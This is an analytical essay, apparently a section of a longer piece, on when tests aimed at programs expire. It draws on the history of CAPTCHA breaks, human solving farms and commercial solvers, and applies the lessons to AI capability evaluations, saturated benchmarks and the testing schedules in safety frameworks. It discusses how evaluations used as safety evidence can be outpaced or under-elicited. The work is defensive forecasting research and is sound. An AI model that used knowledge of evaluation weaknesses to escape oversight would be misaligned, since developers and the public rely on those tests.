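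Crowded text's five-year survival is therefore weaker evidence of its strength than it seems. Few people had a reason to attack it with software, but in December 2009 a blog post reported a program that could read reCAPTCHA's text. Motoyama and colleagues tested the program on 100 challenges from each of two versions and found that it solved 30% of those from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009. reCAPTCHA had changed its text again by late January 2010, and the developer did not update the program.

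Whether this was a break of crowded text depends on how tightly those versions packed their letters. If it was, the defender had at most two years of warning instead of five, and the apparent false alarm was timely. The program also appeared two years before SVHN, the street-number benchmark that most resembled the task, so SVHN's lead time was negative.

Motoyama and colleagues give reason to doubt the 1% tolerance. Many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failed attempts, and a widely used solver lowered a site's overall success rate enough for the site to detect it. A program with a 1% pass rate has about a 6% chance of getting in within six attempts, compared with 70% for one with an 18% pass rate.

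A looser tolerance changes the table little. If websites could tolerate a 20% pass rate, the needed accuracy would rise to 82% for eight characters and 84% for nine pictures. The ImageNet date would move from 2010 to about 2012, still before Google launched the grids, and the other benchmark dates would barely move. For Asirra, however, Golle's 10.3% would no longer count as a break, and the first would be the 42% that Parkhi and colleagues reported in 2012.

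### Choosing the benchmark afterwards

The rule also uses benchmarks chosen after the breaks, an advantage no forecaster had. At the time, a forecaster could just as naturally have chosen other benchmarks or, as was common, waited for programs to match people.

| Family | Generous choice | Lead time | Less generous choice | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded text | MNIST | 15 years | Complete house numbers in SVHN | None |
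| Audio digits | TIDIGITS | 15 years or more | Human parity on Switchboard | 8 years too late |
| Picture grids | ImageNet at the needed accuracy | 6 years | ImageNet at human accuracy | About 1 year |
| Interactive puzzles | OSWorld | 13 months | Scores on the puzzles themselves | None |

With the less generous choices, only EZ-Gimpy and the picture grids still have a positive lead time, so hindsight could explain two of the rule's four successes.

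For audio CAPTCHAs, a close match between benchmark and test helped little by itself. The artificially noisy digits that Kochanski and others built for the purpose matched the test more closely than TIDIGITS did, but they misled designers into relying on noise for security.

A defender could avoid part of this problem by committing to the rule and the benchmark on the day a test launches. For Asirra, that would have meant admitting that no suitable benchmark existed and paying someone to build one from the site's own photographs. Microsoft released such photographs only after Golle's attack.

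### Twelve judgements at once

Breaks surprised people even where public scores had been improving for years, partly because the formula multiplies the accuracies of the individual judgements. If a program's accuracy on each of twelve judgements rises steadily, its pass rate hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. One more percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.04 points to the pass rate when accuracy is around 60%, but about seven points when accuracy is around 95% and the program passes 54% of challenges.

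The curve steepens too late to help a defender. A test with a 1% tolerance fails at 68% accuracy, where the curve is still almost flat. On an ordinary chart, the difference between a safe test and a broken one would be barely visible. A logarithmic chart, which gives equal space to equal ratios, would show the curve rising sixfold between 60% and 70% accuracy.

The same multiplication is central to a dispute about large language models, which generate text piece by piece. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" that small models lack and that appear suddenly and without warning in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. A model gets credit for a sum only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on single digits produces a sudden rise in correct answers.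 When they instead counted how many pieces of an answer needed correcting, they found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size on multiplication and addition.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, cites results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the cube roots of those scores give accuracies per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. The second increase in size was thirteenfold, compared with about twofold for the first. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points for each doubling in size in the first step and 13 in the second, so progress on that measure had slowed slightly.

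Small test sets add to the effect, because a low pass rate often shows up as zero. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that scores of zero became small positive scores when they tested the models on more sums. A CAPTCHA solver with a true pass rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of passing none of 100 challenges. Someone reading that result would see no ability, although the program might be only a few percentage points of accuracy from a break.

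*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives a more general version. If Z is a model's underlying score and a benchmark reports only how often Z exceeds a threshold τ, the reported figure P(Z > τ) can change sharply while Z changes smoothly. CAPTCHA research applies two thresholds, because the website accepts or rejects the whole answer and researchers then describe the scheme as broken or unbroken.

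Berti and colleagues are not convinced that this rules out emergence. They argue that counting the corrections an answer needs is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some results on a logarithmic scale, which can make a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look gradual.

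Neither objection is strong for CAPTCHAs. A program that misreads one letter in eight has done seven-eighths of the work, because each letter in a distorted word counts equally, unlike the digits of a number. A defender who can tolerate one successful attack in 100, or one in 10,000, has to compare success rates as ratios, so the logarithmic scale is the right one.

The experimental replies are more serious. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice exams. It measured the probability they gave to the right answer and their Brier score, which reflects the error in the probabilities they gave to all the answers. Both measures are continuous, yet they improved abruptly once the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. A multiple-choice question requires only one judgement,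 so multiplying success rates across several judgements can't explain the abrupt improvement. If performance on a CAPTCHA's component task improves in a similar way, even a forecaster who tracks the right measure will be surprised.

Other evidence in the survey by Berti and colleagues is mixed. Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Zhao and others may have found a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size that differed only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, so individual results jumped while the proportion of successful models rose smoothly with size.

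That pattern would favour attackers, who need only one good model. If one training run in ten succeeds, ten runs give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success, and the failed runs waste only computing time. A benchmark table that lists a single run for each model could easily leave out the successful one.

Multiplying per-image accuracy to get a pass rate explains how a break looks more than when it happens. Converting the ImageNet winners' accuracy into pass rates on Google's picture grids each year would have shown a fairly steady climb that started above the tolerance. The 2024 news reports seemed sudden only to people who had not followed the earlier figures.

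### Attacks that nobody announced

A break can also look sudden because the people who achieved it didn't publish it right away. In two well-documented cases, Yan and Salah El Ahmad withheld their attack on Microsoft's CAPTCHA for more than six months at the company's request, and Vicarious published its method four years after its press release. It is much less certain whether hobbyists and criminals were ahead of researchers.

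The best-known hobby project was PWNtcha, a program for decoding various companies' CAPTCHAs that Boing Boing (2005) brought to a wide audience that August. The success rates claimed on its website ranged from 49% to 100% on about a dozen simple schemes, but Yan and Salah El Ahmad noted that no technical details were public. The project's code repository, *PWNTCHA*, goes back to about 2004 or 2005. The only link under its "Papers" heading is to the publications of Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST. So at least one person outside universities had connected digit recognition with CAPTCHAs.

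PWNtcha is poor evidence that unpublished attacks were ahead of published ones. The schemes it broke were simple, and by 2004 researchers had already published attacks on the harder ones used by Yahoo!, Google and Ticketmaster.

The stronger case is from early 2008. In November 2007, the programming blog Coding Horror had called the CAPTCHAs of Google, Hotmail and Yahoo "unbreakable". Between 17 January and 22 February 2008, reports appeared that all three had been broken, so to a reader of technology news, three apparently sound tests had failed in about five weeks.

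The Google report came from Websense, a security firm that had watched infected computers sign up for Gmail accounts. A repost of it, *Google's CAPTCHA busted in recent spammer tactics* (2009), describes how each infected computer sent the CAPTCHA to two servers and succeeded about once in five requests. One server received the picture in segments, which would suit a character-recognition program, and sometimes returned only garbage. The other received the whole picture and hosted a page in Russian with instructions to skip pictures the reader couldn't recognise and an offer to pay for correct answers only.

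That page suggests that people were typing many of the answers. According to The Register's *Russian serfs paid $3 a day to break CAPTCHAs* (2008), Google's Brad Taylor said that the sign-ups were "clearly done by humans" because their rate varied with the time of day, including the hours when people left work in particular parts of the world. Taylor was defending his employer's product, but he could also see sign-up data that no outsider had.

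Overton (2008), in *Evading CAPTCHA*, suspected a mixture of programs and people. The success rate of one in five gives that idea some support, because people solved 75% to 90% of reCAPTCHA's challenges in tests by Motoyama and colleagues. But human workers could also have produced a rate that low if they skipped hard pictures or answered too slowly.

Even the Hotmail bot's success rate is uncertain. The usual figure is 30% to 35%, but Microsoft's *Websense reports on breaking Hotmail's CAPTCHA* quotes Websense as saying that one in every eight to ten sign-up attempts succeeded. The two rates may describe different attacks or different stages of one attack.

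Tom's Hardware's *Hackers Crack Gmail's CAPTCHA* dates the first breaks of Yahoo's and Hotmail's CAPTCHAs to July 2007. If software was responsible, criminals were reading Microsoft's Hotmail CAPTCHA in the same summer that Yan and Salah El Ahmad were working on it, about nine months before anyone published a method. That delay would change the lead times in the table only slightly.

Programs sold openly provide firmer evidence, because researchers could test them. Motoyama and colleagues paid $540 for Xrumer, a forum-spamming tool available since 2006. All but one of its CAPTCHA solvers were 100% accurate, and they usually took a second or less. They worked on the default CAPTCHAs of several popular forum packages until the developers changed them. From August 2009 Xrumer could also send challenges to human workers, which suggests that its author found the harder ones too much trouble to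 automate.

Sellers of CAPTCHA solvers claimed much more than anyone verified. A price list reproduced in Coding Horror's *Has CAPTCHA Been “Broken?”* includes a solver for eBay's CAPTCHA with a 70% success rate, priced at $4,000, and one for Ticketmaster's with a 50% success rate. Chellapilla and Simard had passed Ticketmaster's test 4.9% of the time in 2004. The owner of the solving service Captchabot told Krebs on Security (2010) that his workers saw only the puzzles his software had failed to solve. Both sellers were advertising, but if their claims were true, private solvers were in routine commercial use while researchers were still describing some of the same schemes as hard.

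Such claims would change the sorting of the six families only for crowded text. If software really was reading one in five of Gmail's challenges in February 2008, Google's crowding would have failed about as soon as it arrived, and the warning from MNIST that was classed as a false alarm would have been correct. But some of Google's letters still had gaps between them then, so even a real software attack might not have worked on the tighter version.

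### Progress that really was abrupt

Some of the surprise may have been justified. The usual example is the 2012 ImageNet contest, when a deep convolutional network later known as AlexNet cut the winning error rate from 25.8% to 16.4%. Every other team that year got at least a quarter of the pictures wrong.

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates the size of that jump. The error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points the following year. That was almost four years of progress at the earlier pace in a single year, so the report puts AlexNet three years ahead of schedule. The estimate rises to four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and to six if it is measured by the reciprocal. All three estimates fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold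 for a large discontinuity.

All three estimates rely on a trend drawn through two contests, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve entirely ambiguous. If 2011 was an unusually slow year, the jump was smaller than estimated. Even so, an improvement that came three to six years early would ruin a plan to replace a CAPTCHA on a fixed date.

AlexNet made little difference to when the picture grids became breakable at a 1% tolerance, because the winner of the 2010 contest was already accurate enough, but it mattered a great deal at a 20% tolerance. Without AlexNet's jump in accuracy, an error rate falling by 2.4 points a year would have reached 16.4% only in late 2015. Google's launch of the grids in December 2014 would then have come about a year before they became breakable at the 20% tolerance, instead of two years after.

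A second AI Impacts estimate, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), covers a longer period. It finds that image classifiers took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only three more to pass a trained one. It sets the untrained level at 81% accuracy, which a version of AlexNet exceeded in 2012. The trained level is 94.9%, the accuracy of the expert annotator in the study by Russakovsky and colleagues, which programs exceeded in 2015.

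This would help explain why machine vision seemed useless for so long and then suddenly better than people. If passing a test requires getting all nine pictures right, 81% accuracy per picture gives a pass rate of 15%, and 94.9% gives 62%. Multiplying the accuracies makes the three-year crossing look even faster.

The lower end of that range is very uncertain. AI Impacts based it on five staff members and friends, who scored between 74% and 89% with no time limit. The 14 years start with LeNet, a 1998 digit-reading network that never took part in the ImageNet contest. The three-year figure is more reliable, but it would be higher if the typical untrained person scored nearer 74%, because the programs of 2010 and 2011 were already close to that.

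How quickly programs reached human accuracy also matters less for security than it seems. A program needs only about 60% accuracy per picture to break a nine-picture grid and about 68% to break a grid of twelve photographs, both lower than the accuracy of the worst of the five volunteers. Tests of this kind had been breakable for at least two years by the time programs entered the human range. After that, defenders could no longer fix the tests by adding more pictures, because that works only while people are clearly more accurate than programs.

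An abrupt advance is more likely to have happened in reading crowded text than on ImageNet. In 2011, Bursztein and colleagues' program passed none of 1,000 reCAPTCHA challenges, which is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 0.3%. With eight characters per challenge, that rate means finding and reading each character correctly at most 48% of the time. Google's 2013 network read 99.8% of whole words correctly, or about 99.97% of characters. Accuracy on single characters had at least doubled, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the improvement.

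Some of that gain came from reading words without first splitting them into characters, and some from training on millions of examples instead of 500. Nobody published a result from a similar network trained on 5,000 or 50,000 challenges, so it is impossible to tell whether accuracy jumped between 2011 and 2013 or rose steadily with the amount of training data.

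## Estimating when a test aimed at AI systems will expire

CAPTCHAs belong to a wider class of tests that are useful only while AI systems lack some ability. Banks check customers' identities remotely by asking them to turn their head or read out a number on camera, assuming that a program cannot produce a convincing live face and voice. AI developers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. If the model fails, the developer can cite this as evidence that releasing it is safe.

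A model that passes such an evaluation may still be harmless in practice, because real networks have defenders and many test networks do not. But the developer can no longer use the evaluation as evidence that the model is safe, and needs a harder test or a different argument.

### Where the comparison with CAPTCHAs breaks down

Much of the arithmetic for CAPTCHAs also applies to tests aimed at AI systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. If the steps were independent and a model had one chance at each, it would need about 87% accuracy per step (0.01^(1/32)) to complete 1% of attempts. A model can often notice a mistake and retry the step, so the accuracy it needs is lower. A recent version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack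 in 6 of 10 attempts.

A fraudster can pay someone to sit in front of the camera for an identity check, just as attackers paid people to solve CAPTCHAs. A capability evaluation, by contrast, measures what the model itself can do. Often only the evaluators are trying to get the best performance out of the model, and they may give up sooner than an attacker would.

The number of possible retries also varies. A program can attempt a CAPTCHA thousands of times, but a bank may block a customer after a few failures. Someone with a capable model can rehearse a cyberattack in private as often as they like, though a failed attempt on a real network may alert its owner.

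The pass mark is the hardest part to set. A website can base it on how much abuse would cost, but nobody knows what score on a set of hacking exercises makes a model dangerous, so an evaluator has to rely on judgement. Mistakes can also be harder to reverse, because a developer cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them, whereas a website can change a broken CAPTCHA the next day.

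### A procedure and an example

The needed-accuracy formula can still produce a date for any test in this class, if someone applies it in advance:

1. List the abilities that the test assumes programs lack, including the one its designers rely on most. For crowded text, that was finding the letters.
2. Find a public measure of each ability and commit to it in writing. If none exists, as with Asirra, build one from the test's own material.
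3. Measure the best available programs after training them on the test's own challenges and giving them the tools an attacker would have. Otherwise the elicitation gap will make the test look safer than it is.
4. Convert accuracy per step into whole-test success, and use the tolerance to find the needed accuracy.
5. Extrapolate to the needed accuracy at the past rate of progress and at faster rates, and report the whole range of dates.
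6. Set a review at the early end of the range.

At the review, the defender repeats the measurement and decides whether to replace the test. The rule was right about roughly four of the six CAPTCHA families, which is too weak a record to justify replacing a test automatically.

Suppose a test has eight independent steps and a tolerance of 1%. A program then needs an accuracy of 0.01^(1/8), or about 56.2%, on each step. On 1 January 2027 the best trained program gets 40% of steps right, up from 30% a year earlier. At ten percentage points a year, it would close the remaining gap of 16.2 points in about 19.5 months.

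| Speed compared with the past year | Months to 56% | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 19.5 | Mid-August 2028 |
| 1.3 times | 15.0 | Start of April 2028 |
| Twice | 9.7 | Late October 2027 |
| 3 times | 6.5 | Mid-July 2027 |

If progress is twice as fast, the test expires ten months sooner. The review should take place in mid-July 2027, and if a replacement takes three months to build, work on it should start in April.

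The range of speeds in the table comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Also, when scores on a general index rise faster, accuracy on a particular test may not speed up by the same amount. The range is a rough guide to how wrong a forecast that assumes a steady trend can be.

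If each year's accuracy comes from 200 attempted steps, sampling error means the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 percentage points, which is too wide a range to estimate when the test will expire. With 5,000 attempts a year, the range narrows to about 8 to 12 points.

Counting passes of the whole test instead would give almost no warning, since a program with 40% accuracy per step passes only 0.07% of the time. Whole tests are still worth running to check whether errors at different steps are independent. If errors clustered in the same tests, the program would pass more often than independence predicts, and the test would expire sooner.

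### The procedure against the record of 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to be difficult for AI. In July 2025, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, added a research-level section called Tier 4, on which the best score was then about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch had earlier written on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

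We can test the procedure retrospectively using a score from partway through the period. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. A straight line from 5% through 31% reaches 97.6% in about June 2027, nine months too late. At twice that rate of progress, the date is around October 2026, and at three times the rate it is around July. The true date, early September, falls between those two estimates, so a review scheduled for the earlier one would have come about two months before the event. This is one case chosen afterwards, so it is weak evidence that the procedure works.

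Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the original answer key rejected correct answers to all 19 faulty problems, a perfect program could have scored at most 62%. Part of the rise from 31% therefore probably came from the corrections. Someone watching the old scores might have seen them level off near 60% because of these errors and wrongly concluded that programs had reached their limit.

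A harder test can restore the gap for a while. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026, and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four systems solved none.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The best score was 0.50% around the benchmark's release in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* later reported a record of 1.5%, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% by September. The first increase tripled the score, and the second was equivalent to more than three further triplings. A forecaster with only the two early scores had almost nothing to extrapolate from, because both were so close to zero.

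The 62.7% came from software that gives every company's model the same simple way of keeping notes. When ARC Prize let Astra use the memory features that OpenAI had designed for it, the score rose to 99.9%. The difference was larger at low reasoning effort, where the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. A defender who tested only with the standard software would have thought the test had years left. This is why the third step of the procedure calls for testing with the tools an attacker would have.

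ARC Prize's own forecast was also wrong. Before the launch, its researchers expected that programs able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people, but Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

### When the trend itself changes

AISI tracks the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

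A test that will expire when models can handle tasks eight times as long as they can now has three doublings left. That is 24 months by the November estimate and 14 months by the February estimate. Three months of new evidence therefore moved the expiry date ten months earlier, counted from the same starting point.

AISI checked how much its estimate depended on any single model by leaving one out at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts three doublings at 12 to 15 months. This narrow range reflects only the choice of past models. AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction, and the next two models broke the trend. An interval for an expiry date should also allow for a change of trend, and the size of past revisions is a better guide to how much to allow than the scatter around a fitted line.

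Tests would need to be repeated on later versions of a model as well as on new releases. AISI had already tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview when a later one completed the 32-step attack 6 times in 10. The later version also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had done.

Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. AISI limits the amount of text a model may process per task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a task length. METR had the same problem with its suite of mostly software tasks, and a notice on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As models solve more of the suite, the choice of statistical method matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the results for recent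 models by up to 20% but changed the results for older models less.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from these tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models did poorly where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

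In the eight-step example, it would not matter if scores bunched near the top of the benchmark, because the needed accuracy of 56% is near the middle of the scale, where a benchmark separates programs best. Bunched scores are a serious problem for an evaluation meant to rule out danger if the dangerous level lies beyond the hardest task.

Experts have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and practised forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR later estimated a factor of about 2.

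In another forecast, researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that models might solve 7-minute tasks by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by 2030 without writing out their reasoning. The same group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra can probably already handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly exhausted the test suite and the researchers had to add invented results for longer tasks, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the forecast for 2028.

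All of these examples are subject to selection bias, because people write about benchmarks that are beaten quickly, while tests on which scores barely move attract little comment. The record supports allowing for double or triple speed when scheduling a review, but it doesn't show that progress is usually that fast.

### The case that benchmarks exaggerate

A high benchmark score does not always reflect a usable ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Some of the problems had been in leading models' training data, so part of the models' success could have come from memorization.

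OpenAI's audit also found faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59.4% had such checks, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A program that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so a higher score might partly reflect memorised answers. Memorisation makes an estimated expiry date too early, while faulty checks make it too late, and the headline score is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

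In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues more broadly that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks models can handle in real work. Using data from inside AI companies, he finds that models could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI, at an 80% success rate. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If ability on real work doubled every four months, closing a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months, but Naam finds that this ability has been growing much more slowly than benchmark trends imply. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

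This is a good objection to using benchmarks to predict when AI will replace researchers. It is much weaker for a CAPTCHA, which is a short task with clear instructions and automatic marking. It also relies on an 80% success rate, which an employer might want but an attacker does not need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, and even the March rate is far above a 1% tolerance.

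But retries help less than those percentages suggest. METR reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third and always failed on another third, so retrying could change the outcome only on the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An average over many kinds of task is therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance on the particular steps in a test.

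The objection means that a capability evaluation may stop being reassuring well before models can do the harm it was meant to rule out. A developer who schedules the review early may therefore build a harder test sooner than necessary. Relying on the gap between benchmarks and real work to justify a later review requires knowing how large that gap is for the specific danger. The internal figures from OpenAI and Google don't measure this, because they concern ordinary research.

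### Margins and dates in safety frameworks

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would require stronger precautions and how the company will test for them. Some have included early-warning margins. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. Because that margin was wider than the interval between tests, a model should have triggered the warning before it became dangerous.

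Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took a similar approach. In the May 2024 version, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The February 2025 version added alert thresholds, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next tests.

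These rules determine when a developer should test a model again. None of those versions sets a date for replacing the test itself, so a company could follow the rules while using an evaluation that had become too easy or too full of errors to be informative.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes a threshold that can apply before the speed-up it describes has happened. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times,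 so both views are possible.

A speed-up of that size would also weaken any rule that sets deadlines in months. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after six calendar months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. If progress becomes twice as fast, a model can improve as much in those six months as it previously did in a year.
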